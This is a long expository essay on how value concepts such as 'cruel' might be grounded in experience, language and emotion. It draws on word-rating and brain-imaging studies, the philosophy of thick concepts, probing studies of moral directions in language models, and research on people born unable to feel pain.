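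Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Abstract conceptual feature ratings* (Crutch, Troche and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier study in which opposites like "good" and "bad" were at least as similar as synonyms like "good" and "great" on every dimension except polarity (how positive or negative a word is). A profile of a value word therefore needs some evaluative component, though that component may itself have parts.

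The choice of dimensions has odd effects outside ethics too. Wingfield and Connell's measure captures a resemblance between "toddler" and "detonation", which text-based measures generally miss, but it isn't designed to capture the link between "bee" and "honey". Overall, their measure predicted people's judgements of similarity about as well as text-based measures did, and explained some of the judgements that those measures missed.

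### What people list for abstract words

Ratings can only measure the components that researchers thought to ask about. Harpaintner and colleagues instead gave 60 people at Ulm University lists of abstract German nouns and asked them to write down about four properties, situations or associations for each. Ten people saw each noun, and the final analysis included 296 nouns.

Two coders then sorted the answers. For "sympathy", they would count "hug" as a sensorimotor feature (specifically a movement), "friends" as a social constellation, and "joy" as an internal state or emotion. "Sun" and "karma" would count as verbal associations. The coders agreed on about 77% of answers.

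On average, 34% of the properties for a word were sensorimotor, 33% were internal states or emotions, 26% were verbal associations and 8% were social. The sensorimotor share is surprisingly large, given that Harpaintner and colleagues chose the words because their referents can't be directly perceived. Most of the sensorimotor properties involved sight (15% of all properties) or movement (13%).

Individual words varied widely around these averages, with the sensorimotor share ranging from nothing to 92%. Harpaintner and colleagues removed ten outliers, grouped the remaining words by their mixture of properties, and found three clusters. The largest had 131 words with many sensorimotor properties, including "observation" and "fitness". Another had 113 words, such as "argument" and "criticism", with many internal states and more social properties than the other clusters. The last had 42 words,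 including "dignity", for which people mostly gave verbal associations. So at least one important value word may depend on language more than most abstract words do. When they grouped the words again by sensory and motor properties alone, "beauty" and "vanity" were both in a visual cluster.

The study is less informative about value words than it could have been, because the coders put evaluations in the same category as emotions. For example, "criticism is unpleasant to hear" and "criticism is a good thing" might both have been counted as "internal state" responses.

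The results also don't fit very neatly with people's ratings of interoception, in which sensations inside the body were prominent for abstract words. These sensations made up just 1.3% of the properties. This is probably partly because "joy" was coded as an emotion, and only things like stomach ache were coded as interoceptive. People may also notice these sensations mainly when asked about them.

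Harpaintner and colleagues acknowledge that lists like these can't be used to decide between theories of how the brain stores concepts. Someone might write "hug" for "sympathy" because the word set off a faint simulation of hugging, or because the two words often occur together.

### Whether the components matter

A better test is whether the components predict something people do without thinking about them. In *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, Fernandino and Conant (2023) used semantic priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster just after seeing one with a similar meaning. They had 31 people decide as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real words. Participants were told to ignore another word, the prime, which appeared for 150 milliseconds before each string. Each of 210 nouns appeared in two sessions about a week apart, after a different prime each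 time. People should have responded faster to a noun after the prime that was closer to it in meaning.

Fernandino and Conant compared ten ways of measuring similarity between word meanings. Two used experiential ratings, one on 48 of Binder's attributes and the other on nine of the eleven Lancaster dimensions. Five used statistics of text, including word2vec and GloVe, and three used taxonomies, including WordNet. They then applied representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of items are similar in both.

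All ten measures predicted priming to some extent, which isn't surprising since they overlap a great deal. To separate them, Fernandino and Conant removed what one measure predicted and checked whether another could predict any of the rest. Once they removed what the 48 attributes predicted, none of the text-based or taxonomic measures was a statistically significant predictor of the rest. But when they removed what all eight text-based and taxonomic measures predicted together, the 48 attributes still predicted priming.

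Fernandino and Conant tested whether human ratings have an unfair advantage over statistics of text, whatever the ratings are about. They used 12 rated features that don't correspond clearly to major brain systems, such as "complexity" and "musicality". These features did worse than the nine Lancaster dimensions, so the choice of dimensions seems to matter.

This is fairly strong evidence that similarity in experience shapes how people process words, but it doesn't show that text lacks the relevant information. The text-based measures came from older methods like word2vec, which learn far less from text than current language models do, and Fernandino and Conant accept that a different kind of text-based measure might do better. Only 53 of the 210 nouns were abstract, too few for a reliable separate result for abstract nouns. And since raters know how people talk as well as how things feel,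 the "experiential" ratings probably reflect some knowledge of language.

Crutch and colleagues found a similar pattern in a man whose stroke had damaged his understanding of words. They had 365 people rate 400 nouns on 12 scales, including sensation, emotion, social interaction and morality. The patient heard a word and pointed to one of two written words. He made more mistakes when the two words had similar ratings ("attitude" and "belief", for instance), as expected if he was confusing their meanings. The words' similarity in text, measured by an older method called latent semantic analysis, did not predict his mistakes, and neither did any single scale. All the words in the main test were abstract, which makes the result more relevant to value concepts, but it comes from one patient.

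Brain imaging suggests a larger role for text. In *Indirect experiential grounding*, Ulrich, Harpaintner and colleagues (2025) scanned 51 psychologists and psychology students while they read abstract psychological terms such as "melancholy" and "flashback". They measured how similar the terms were in a text-based model, then looked for parts of the brain where similar terms produced similar patterns of activity. They found such areas mainly in the visual cortex, with smaller ones in regions involved in movement. Of the matching tissue, 84% also responded when participants looked at pictures, and 9% when they squeezed a ball.

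Ulrich and colleagues explain this by indirect grounding. People know many words from both language and experience, and learn from these how the two correspond. They can then apply this correspondence to words they know only from language. Harnad's account of learning "foal" is similar but relies on a definition, whereas indirect grounding relies on patterns of word use. If this is right, text-based similarity and experiential grounding are less opposed than the priming study suggests, because the brain converts one into the other.

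The study supports only part of this explanation. It shows a match between word statistics and activity in sensory areas, but not that people extend the correspondence to new words or that the activity helps them understand those words. The picture task compared looking at objects with looking at a cross, which activates a large part of the brain, so the 84% overlap is less specific than it seems. A second measure of similarity, based on properties participants listed for the terms, matched activity in broadly similar areas. The two measures were barely correlated (0.08), yet Ulrich and colleagues found no significant difference in how well they matched brain activity.

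Carota and colleagues did find a difference when they scanned 23 people reading 96 words for actions, animals, foods and tools. The words' similarity in text, measured with GloVe, matched activity in left frontal and anterior temporal areas. Their similarity in experiential ratings matched activity further back in the temporal lobe and in a strip involved in movement. A combined measure matched activity in nine of the regions examined, compared with seven for the experiential ratings alone and three for the text-based measure.

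This is evidence against the claim that experience explains everything and text adds nothing. It is compatible with the priming result, since a response time reflects the combined activity of many brain areas, and the text-based areas may contribute little to a quick decision about whether something is a word. Carota and colleagues didn't include any abstract words, so how the brain divides the processing of a word like "cruelty" is still an open question.

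### Experience-like structure

So far, "similar" has meant that two words have similar ratings or uses, but experiences can also be similar. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and embarrassment feels closer to shame than to boredom. If people compare enough pairs, researchers can plot the experiences as points in a space, with similar ones close together. Philosophers call this a quality space.

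Austen Clark and David Rosenthal have developed different versions of the quality-space hypothesis, which is that an experience has its particular character because of its position in a quality space. On this view, to look orange is to look like something between red and yellow, very different from blue, and so on for its relations to all the other colors.

Experience-like structure is the pattern of components and similarities found in human experience. A system has this structure to the extent that its internal states follow the same pattern, for instance if its state for embarrassment is closer to its state for shame than to its state for boredom. The definition doesn't require the system to feel anything, so it also applies to a spreadsheet of people's emotion ratings, which has much of this structure but presumably no feelings.

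Separating structure from feeling like this might be hard for someone who accepts the strongest form of the quality-space hypothesis, on which the character of an experience is nothing more than its position in the space. The usual objection is that two different kinds of experience could share one structure. A person could match levels of brightness to levels of loudness step for step, but a bright light doesn't feel like a loud noise. Defenders can reply that the two structures differ once we include their other relations, because brightness combines with colour and loudness with pitch.

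John Locke's puzzle about colour is harder to answer this way. Perhaps one person's experience of marigolds is like another's experience of violets, with all their other colours swapped to match. They would agree about which colours are similar, and neither would notice the difference. The standard reply is that human colour space is asymmetrical. For example, yellow turns brown when it gets darker, while dark blue still looks blue, so a swap would be detectable. But this reply depends on a peculiarity of human colour vision, and other quality spaces might be more symmetrical.

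For values, the worrying swap is between good and bad. In the example with three words, reversing the signs in the valence column makes "cruelty" pleasant and "courage" and "fairness" unpleasant, but all three similarities stay the same. Human emotion is probably less symmetrical than this (pain is harder to ignore than comfort), so a complete reversal might be detectable in a richer set of ratings. Still, a system could match the human pattern of similarities quite closely and have its values reversed. To rule this out, researchers would also have to check how the system's states affect its behavior, such as whether the one for cruelty leads it to avoid hurting anyone.

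## Whether value concepts break down into such parts

In the three-word example, valence was a separate column that researchers could fill in or leave out without changing the others. If value words work like that, a developer could measure the descriptive parts of "cruelty", add the evaluation separately, and so capture the whole concept. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is possible.

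Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin concepts, because people can apply them while describing almost nothing. "Cruel", "selfish" and "courageous" are thick concepts, which people use to both evaluate and describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act selfish normally conveys that it is bad in some way, but not every bad act is selfish. The agent must also put their own interests ahead of other people's. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, though R. M. Hare had drawn much the same distinction in 1952.

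### Taking cruelty apart

A reasonable first list of the parts of cruelty includes an agent who acts intentionally, someone who suffers, the agent's indifference to the suffering or pleasure in it, and disapproval from whoever uses the word.

*From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) includes Hilary Putnam's example of surgeons before anaesthesia, who caused terrible pain on purpose but were not normally being cruel. The list gets this right, because most of them presumably wished the operations didn't hurt. A surgeon who has stopped noticing the screams is a harder case. This surgeon is indifferent to the suffering, yet an amputation that saves the patient's life doesn't seem cruel.

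Cruelty is harder to break down into such parts when the case is teasing. Someone who teases an old friend about his driving may enjoy watching him squirm, and nobody minds. The same joke is cruel if the target is an insecure learner who has just failed a driving test. The amount of suffering clearly matters, but no particular amount makes teasing cruel. People seem to judge whether the hurt is too much for the sake of a joke, which is already a value judgment.

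A cat may repeatedly catch and release a mouse for twenty minutes. The mouse suffers, and the cat acts on purpose and is at best indifferent to the suffering, yet most people don't condemn the cat. This may be because the cat doesn't understand that the mouse is suffering, in which case the list needs another descriptive part. Or the cat may meet the whole description, with only the disapproval missing.

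In another of Putnam's examples, someone debauches a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent. This could be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any pain. So "suffering" is too narrow, and the obvious replacements, such as "harm" and "loss", already imply that something bad has happened.

### The argument against taking it apart

John McDowell argued in 1981 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable, and Williams later made a similar argument. Imagine an outsider who can observe everything people do but doesn't share the concern behind the word "cruel", even in imagination. The argument goes roughly like this:

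1. Suppose "cruel" comes apart into a description and an evaluation, and the description fits all and only the cruel acts. Then the outsider could learn the description and use it to pick out cruel acts in new cases.
2. The outsider couldn't do this.
3. So "cruel" doesn't come apart in this way.

People usually support the claim about the outsider by arguing that cruel acts have no common pattern apart from their cruelty. Someone kicks a dog, someone reads a shy colleague's diary aloud at a party, and a guard falsely tells a prisoner that he is going home tomorrow. These acts don't share a movement, an injury or an amount of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Margaret Little for the point that people struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of "cruel".

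On this view, someone can learn to apply a value concept without sharing the values behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "chaste". Williams thought an anthropologist could learn to apply the word without accepting the sexual morality behind it, but would at least have to "grasp imaginatively" its point.

McDowell allows that the ordinary facts settle whether an act is cruel, so two acts that are alike in every other way must be equally cruel. But he claims that cruel acts, even in a very long list, may not form a group that anyone could recognise without the evaluation.

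The case for shapelessness is also weaker than it can sound. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen found no direct argument in the literature that evaluative words are shapeless. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen had seen anyone explicitly defend was that, for all we know, they are shapeless. If cruel acts followed a descriptive pattern too complicated for people to state or think, they would still have a shape. This matters for neural networks, which often learn patterns nobody can put into words.

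### Separating the parts anyway

Hare thought the outsider would succeed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the outsider could compare new cases with old ones and infer from the similarities whether the word applied, which is roughly how a trained classifier works. Hare also pointed out that people can already use a thick word without its evaluation by putting the word in scare quotes.

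Elstein and Hurka concede that the outsider would fail, but deny that this makes thick concepts indivisible. McDowell and Williams assume that if a word has a descriptive part, that part must fully determine what the word applies to. Elstein and Hurka give two ways it could determine this only in part.

The description in a value concept can name a general type of property and leave the rest to evaluation. On this analysis, a just distribution is one that is good because of some property it has as a distribution. An egalitarian thinks this property is equality, while someone else thinks it is a match between what people get and what they deserve. They share a concept but disagree about what makes distributions good. But someone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" has misused the term, because helping a stranger isn't a distribution.

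The other way is to embed a second evaluation inside the description. Courage involves accepting a risk of harm for something good enough to justify the risk. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous, but someone who dies rather than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. For cruelty, Elstein and Hurka replace "pain" with "some evil", so that a cruel person causes an evil out of desire for it or with indifference to it. This covers the young person's lost talent, as long as losing it is an evil or deprives them of a great good. The outsider can't apply "cruel" without knowing which things are evils, but every part of the analysis is still either a plain description or a thin evaluation.

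One objection is that people can't tell which evils matter to cruelty unless they already understand cruelty. Elstein and Hurka consider a similar objection about virtues such as courage. They accept that thick judgements can be evidence for thin ones, but argue that the thin judgements explain the thick ones. On their view, the Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth preserving. Similarly, destroying someone's talent seems to be cruel because the loss is bad. This order of explanation is less obvious for humiliation, which is hard to describe without words like "degrading".

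Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has much to do with values. The things we call "pain" or "belief" may have nothing in common that we could state without psychological words. Those words would then be shapeless too, without dramatic consequences for the philosophy of mind. Shapelessness would be common to many kinds of words, so its presence in "cruel" wouldn't show that description and evaluation had fused.

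The meaning of "cruel" may even contain no evaluation, and people may merely convey one when they use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives evidence on both sides. It sounds contradictory to say that making fun of an insecure person was cruel but in no way bad for being cruel, which suggests that the badness is part of the meaning. But people who reject the morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say even "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?". If approval were part of what people assert with the word, negating it should cancel the approval.

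### Predictions for a machine

Though not about machines, these arguments suggest different results for a machine that learns the parts of "cruel" separately, for instance from people's ratings of how much an act hurt and whether the agent cared.

If Hare is right, the machine needs only the descriptive parts to sort new cases about as well as people do, and a developer could attach the disapproval afterwards. On Elstein and Hurka's account, this machine would make mistakes wherever a case depended on what counts as an evil, as with the lost talent. Adding a separately learned sense of good and bad should fix those mistakes and also improve its judgements of courage. On McDowell and Williams's view, some mistakes would remain even then, because the machine could learn which acts count as cruel only from judgements of cruelty themselves. If Väyrynen is right, a machine that had to learn "pain"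 without any psychological information might fail just as badly, so a failure with "cruel" would mean little without that comparison.

A language model that applies "cruel" well to new cases doesn't settle the dispute, because its training text is full of praise, complaints and condemnation. Its position is therefore closer to the anthropologist's than to an outsider's. A proper test would have to keep evaluations out of the training data, which would be difficult because so many ordinary descriptions contain them.

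### Semantic primes

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard take the idea of separable parts further than almost anyone else. They argue that every language has ways to express about 65 simple meanings, called semantic primes, which include "someone", "do", "want", "feel", "because", "good" and "bad". They define other words with explications, which are short paraphrases built from these primes. An explication of "X did something cruel to Y" in this style (an illustration, not one of theirs) might be:

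- X did something to Y
- before this, X knew: "if I do this, something very bad will happen to Y"
- because X did this, something very bad happened to Y
- X did not feel something bad because of this
- people can think about it like this: "it is very bad if someone does something like this"

This explication has the structure that Elstein and Hurka proposed, with an embedded evaluation of what happens to Y and an overall evaluation of the act. The cat doesn't count as cruel, because it presumably doesn't know that anything bad will happen to the mouse. But the surgeon who no longer notices the screams may meet every condition except the last. The last condition therefore helps determine which acts count as cruel, as well as expressing disapproval, since without it the explication would cover acts that aren't cruel.

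Primes also bear on Harnad's problem of the dictionary. Harnad's group found that someone who understood roughly 1,000 words could learn all the others from definitions. If Wierzbicka and Goddard are right, 65 meanings could in principle be enough. But the chain of definitions ends at primes such as "feel", "want", "good" and "bad", which a system without feelings or needs might have trouble understanding.

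The method has no mechanical procedure for finding an explication or for choosing between two that both seem right. It is also hard to test whether the primes are universal, because when a language seems to lack a word for one, a defender can often say that some word expresses it in one of several senses. Even if the primes are universal, the value concepts built from them need not be. Wierzbicka has argued that "fair" is a peculiarly English concept, with no exact equivalent in most other languages.

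Linguists take a long time to write explications. In *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) trained language models with one billion and eight billion parameters to write them. Both did better than GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on automatic measures of accuracy and of how well the explications translated. This makes it feasible to produce explications for a whole dictionary, but it doesn't show that the models connect the word "feel" to any feeling.

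### Harm as a pair

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's 2018 theory of dyadic morality has far fewer parts. On their account, people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable patient (the one acted on). Harm is a matter of degree, and the judgment depends on how much harm people perceive. An act seems immoral when it breaks a norm, provokes negative feeling and appears harmful.

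The theory explains the teasing case better than the original list did, because the insecure learner is more vulnerable than the old friend, so the same joke fits the template better. It also explains why people hesitate over the cat, which isn't much of an agent. But it leaves out the attitude that separates cruelty from many other wrongs. A burglar who robs a pensioner for the money intentionally causes a vulnerable person a loss, but may still be less cruel than someone who breaks one of her ornaments to watch her cry.

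Schein and Gray meant the template to cover all of morality, including acts that seem harmless, such as privately desecrating a holy book. In five experiments published in 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward found that people tend to see victims in such acts, and do so quickly and automatically. Critics reply that people may see a victim because they have already decided that the act is wrong. They also say that "harm" becomes too broad if it includes perceived harm to someone's soul or to society. If any wrong can count as harmful in the eyes of the person condemning it, the theory is difficult to refute.

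### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory divides morality as a whole into several foundations, one of which is care. It treats cruelty as an example of the bad side of care and doesn't break the concept down, so it doesn't explain what distinguishes cruelty from other failures of care, such as neglect.

Researchers also disagree about how many foundations there are. A recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Reblitz-Richardson mentions a rival theory, by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, which derives seven moral domains from problems of cooperation. Moral foundations theory also sorts its foundations into two higher-level groups: care and fairness, which concern individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity), which bind groups. Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which this grouping was not stable, suggesting that it may partly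 reflect Western samples.

### How models arrange moral concepts

Researchers can also look for these parts in language models. In the August 2026 study that found overlapping directions for six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson described three possible arrangements. The directions could merge into a single detector for moral text, be completely unrelated, or be distinct but overlapping. Their average similarity of 0.26 fits the third.

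This kind of overlap can be an artefact. When Reblitz-Richardson compared each of six non-moral concepts with the same neutral sentences, the concepts' directions had an average similarity of 0.53 because all six contrasts shared that neutral text. The moral probes did not have this problem, because each moral sentence had its own matched neutral sentence. But moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would distinguish a shared moral component from a shared emotional one.

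Reblitz-Richardson then looked at dilemmas, using 300 short scenarios that each put two foundations in conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. Each of the 15 pairs of foundations had 20 scenarios and its own probe.

If the model builds dilemmas out of foundations, the direction for care–authority dilemmas should lie partly in the plane that contains the care and authority directions. To see how to measure this, suppose that care is (1, 0, 0), authority is (0, 1, 0) and the dilemma direction is (0.26, 0.22, 0.94), which has length one. The share inside the plane is

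0.26² + 0.22² ≈ 0.12,

or 12%, and the other 88% is in the remaining dimension. (Real foundation directions aren't at right angles, so the calculation has to correct for their overlap first.)

The real average, taking the best layer for each pair, was also about 12%. The planes of foundations that weren't involved in the dilemma captured 4.4%, so the right foundations captured about 2.7 times as much. They captured more at every layer, and the two foundations in a dilemma usually contributed about equally. Dilemmas with a foundation in common had more similar directions (0.27) than other dilemmas (0.20). A larger model with seven billion parameters gave much the same ratio.

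So the directions for dilemmas are built partly from foundations. What the other 88% represents is much less clear. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that it represents the conflict itself, but thinks some of it is probably style, since the dilemmas were little stories and the single-foundation examples were plain statements.

Measurement error may also account for much of the remainder. Reblitz-Richardson checked the foundation directions by estimating them again from an independent set of vignettes. The two directions for care had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, so each captured about 4% of the other (0.19²). The check used a different method and only five vignettes per foundation, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if two estimates of the same foundation can differ this much, a large remainder is weak evidence that dilemmas contain something new.

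In a January 2026 study, Yu and colleagues used human-labelled Reddit posts to measure the distances between foundations in 14 models. Neither their study nor Reblitz-Richardson's recovered the theory's two groups, though Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test could not have confirmed them anyway, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were very close in all 14 models, that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and that sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12. Loyalty and authority were also the first to group together at the middle layer that Reblitz-Richardson examined most closely. But care and sanctity often grouped together in Reblitz-Richardson's models, whereas Yu and colleagues found both relatively isolated. The studies used different models, texts and measures of distance,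 so it is hard to say which arrangement is more typical.

Both studies started with the foundations and looked for directions that matched them. Reblitz-Richardson also had an algorithm group the activations for moral sentences without any labels. The groups barely matched the foundations, with a best score of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A probe can therefore find a direction for loyalty even if the distinction between loyalty and the other foundations isn't a major part of how the model organises moral text.

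Yu and colleagues argue that the separate directions are evidence for several moral foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. This seems too quick, because text about betrayal and text about contamination differ in topic, so a model should represent them differently even if people condemn both because they perceive harm. The component that all six of Reblitz-Richardson's directions share could even reflect something like Schein and Gray's template. A more direct test would find directions for the agent's intention, the damage and the victim's vulnerability, remove each in turn, and check whether the model's judgements of disloyal and impure acts changed along with its judgements of cruel ones.

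## Whether understanding a value requires having felt something

Nearly every definition of "cruel" uses "pain", "suffering" or "feel". Someone who has never been in pain can learn these words from other people and learn from a textbook what happens in the nerves when a hand touches a hot stove. Philosophers disagree about whether this person would still fail to understand something about why cruelty is bad.

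### The first pain

*Feeling pain for the very first time* (Kahane, 2009) argues that someone who has never felt pain would not fully understand its badness. It adapts Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts.

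Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, describes a version for pain. Mary was born unable to feel any, and has studied its physiology completely. She finds a cure, takes it, and then burns her hand. With a few steps filled in, Kahane's argument about such a person is:

1. Before the burn, Mary knows all the ordinary facts about pain, including how hard people try to avoid it.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns what pain is like.
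3. She thereby learns something about value too. Pain is bad, and there is a reason to stop it.
4. According to internalism, a person's reasons for acting depend on that person's own desires and other motivations.
5. Internalism can't explain what Mary has learned about value.
6. So internalism is false.

Step 5 presumably rests on the idea that an internalist Mary could have worked everything out in advance. She could predict that she would want the pain to stop, and infer that she would then have a reason to stop it. Ventham (2018) defends a theory of the kind Kahane attacks, on which people have a reason to do something only if it could satisfy one of their desires, or they believe it could.

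Kahane was arguing about reasons for action, not machines. Applying the argument to language models, which have read a great deal about pain but presumably never felt any, requires some care with step 3. Mary already believed that pain was bad because everyone had told her so, and people know many things on the word of others. Mørch more plausibly describes what she gains as knowledge of *why* pain is bad. It is less worrying for a machine to lack that knowledge than to not know that pain is bad. A system that knew only from other people that pain was bad could still be right about it every time, provided that what they had told it covered the case.

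Internalists can also explain why the badness seems to belong to the pain itself. Bernard Williams gave internalism its best-known form. According to *The authority and politics of epiphanic experience*, his view allows people's motivations to shape their thinking without appearing in it. Mary may look at her hand and think "this is bad" even though her wish for the pain to stop gives her the reason.

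In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee defends a claim close to step 3, that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. Lee's exercise for doubters is to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand on it and ask whether anyone having exactly that experience would be having a bad experience.

The obvious objection is that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Lee replies that this changes little if people dislike pain because it hurts, since the hurting still explains why pain is bad, through the dislike it causes. It also changes little if pain hurts because people dislike it. The objection works only if hurting and dislike are independent. In that case, someone in exactly the same agony who did not dislike it would not be having a bad experience, which Lee finds very hard to believe.

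Lee also imagines people whose pains hurt as much as anyone's but who conclude from them that pain is good. They seem more confused than people with strange beliefs about killing. Lee's explanation is that the experience itself gives them evidence against their belief. If somebody reversed the valence column in a table of word ratings, the table would contain no similar evidence of the error.

However, Lee makes this claim only about the value of experiences, and leaves obligations and other ethical matters aside. If Lee is right, someone who has never felt pain lacks a way of knowing that the pain cruelty causes is bad. They might also not understand how it hurts to be cheated, but it doesn't follow that they would misunderstand the rest of fairness.

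### Abilities and new ways of thinking

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow raised an objection to Jackson's argument that also applies to Kahane's. They held that Mary learns no new facts and only gains abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining an experience. Lewis also included prediction. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can reliably predict whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. If the burn gives Mary only abilities like these, a machine might get some of them in another way.

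*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* grants that Mary gains only abilities, but points out that this doesn't settle whether she learns new facts in gaining them. Mørch replies differently, by imagining Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can immediately predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have a further reason not to. Mørch accepts that evolution might have given people an ability to make such predictions, much as infants seem to expect, without much evidence, that objects can't push each other from a distance. But adults who think about it find no reason why objects couldn't, whereas Maya understands why people avoid pain.

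If Mørch is right, Maya learns from the pain of one nail what a language model has to learn from many descriptions, but its training data includes those descriptions.

The other objection is that Mary only comes to think about a fact she already knew in a new way. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, and then realising that the bag was in his own cart. He already knew that somebody was making a mess. Realising that he was that person made him stop and tidy up, but it taught him no fact about the shop that a security guard watching him would have lacked. Mary's burn might likewise change how she acts without teaching her a new fact. Mørch replies that Perry stopped only because he also wanted not to make a mess, whereas pain seems to make people act without any extra desire.

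The philosopher Derek Ball goes further and argues that no concept requires having had a particular experience. On this view, Mary already has the same concept of seeing red as everyone else before she leaves her room. If the same is true of pain, someone who has never felt it can still have the ordinary concept, though a language model might lack it for other reasons.

Mørch concedes that Kahane's argument is more vulnerable to these objections than an argument about why people *do* avoid pain. Perhaps the burn only gives Mary a strong attitude against pain, which she expresses by calling it bad. Many philosophers have held that all moral judgement works this way.

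### Moral concepts made of feelings

David Hume wrote in 1740 that morality is "more properly felt than judged of". He argued that someone who examines a deliberate murder will find motives, actions and a corpse, but won't find the vice until they notice their own disapproval. Philosophers call this kind of view sentimentalism.

Jesse Prinz argues in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) that the concept of wrongness consists of a sentiment, a standing disposition to feel certain emotions. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong tends to feel angry at a thief and guilty about stealing. They needn't feel anything when they make the judgement, just as a person can be afraid of spiders when there are none in the room. But without the disposition, they would only know what other people call wrong. Prinz also thinks that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, so on his account a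 system with neither a body nor emotions couldn't judge that anything was wrong.

This explains why people who sincerely condemn something are usually moved to avoid it, and why they often keep condemning it after running out of reasons. Experiments on passing moods support the view less than they once seemed to. Early studies found that people made harsher moral judgements just after smelling or seeing something disgusting. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies and found a very small effect, which might disappear after allowing for unpublished results. Prinz can reply that the effect of a bad smell has no bearing on his view, which is about lasting dispositions.

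On the rival view, knowing how to reason with a value word is enough to understand it. Someone has the concept of wrongness if they can see that harm done by accident may be excusable when the same harm done out of malice isn't, that a wrong calls for an apology, and so on. People sometimes seem to make such judgements with little feeling. A severely depressed mother may feel nothing and still judge that it would be wrong to leave her children without dinner. Prinz could say that she is still disposed to have the relevant feelings but the illness is blocking them, or that she is relying on judgements she made when she was well. A sentimentalist also needs reasoning to explain how people correct their feelings, as when a football fan admits that the referee who enraged him was right.

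If the sentimentalists are right, people who lack a relevant feeling should have trouble understanding the concept, or only imitate how other people use it. If reasoning is enough, they should understand it well from what they learn through words.

### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, never feel pain from a burn or a broken bone. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve of them in a 2006 study. The participants rated written descriptions of painful events much as a comparison group did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched film clips of injuries in which the victim's reactions could be neither seen nor heard, their pain ratings were lower and more varied than the comparison group's. Among the participants with the condition, but not in the comparison group, those who scored higher on emotional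 empathy rated the injuries as more painful.

So they got most of the knowledge from words and from watching other people, but they had trouble when nobody described the event or cried out. A similar gap would be a problem for a system that is supposed to avoid harm, because it will sometimes have to recognise a harm that nobody has complained about.

The same team later scanned the brains of about a dozen people who had never felt pain. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) reports that seeing other people's pain activated their anterior insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex, just as it did in the comparison group. These areas also respond when most people are in pain themselves. Among the people who had never felt pain, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in other areas near the middle of the brain. Newton concludes that doctors can empathise with pain they have never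 had.

If a language model feels nothing, it is a more extreme case than people born without pain, who have still been nauseous, frightened and heartbroken. That may be the important difference. Aydede's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* reviews Nikola Grahek's book of the same title, which discusses people with pain asymbolia, who report pain that doesn't bother them. As Mørch explains, Grahek concluded that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, and that either can occur alone. People who lack the sensation from birth may therefore know unpleasantness well from other sources, and could use it to understand what a burn is like for someone else. A model, however, has read about far more injuries than any patient has, and we can't tell from the studies how far that would make up for never having felt anything.

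Hypnosis can temporarily reduce pain in people who already know well what pain feels like. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) scanned 20 people and analysed data from 17. An anaesthesiologist hypnotised the participants to make their right hand numb, which raised the temperature they called painful by 1.3 degrees on average. When they were not hypnotised, pictures of hands in painful surgical situations produced more activity than painless pictures in areas including the anterior insula and the amygdala. Under hypnosis, this difference was no longer significant in the pain-related areas. Responses to rare pictures of other body parts didn't fall, so the participants had not simply stopped paying attention.

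This seems to conflict with the scans of people born without pain, whose insula responded normally. Braboszcz and colleagues suggest that those people get the same result more deliberately, such as by taking the other person's perspective. If so, most people use their own pain system to respond to someone else's pain, but a person who has never had a working one can find a substitute. The hypnosis study doesn't show whether anyone's understanding suffered, because participants only had to press a button when they saw a left hand and never said how painful the pictures looked. *The Anatomy of Suffering* (Zaki, Wager and colleagues, 2016) also describes a disagreement among researchers about how far felt pain and empathic pain overlap in the brain.

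### Colour words without sight

People born blind are the nearest real equivalent of Jackson's Mary, and they know a good deal about colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Talking to other people had apparently taught the blind adults how colour works better than it had taught them the colours of particular things.

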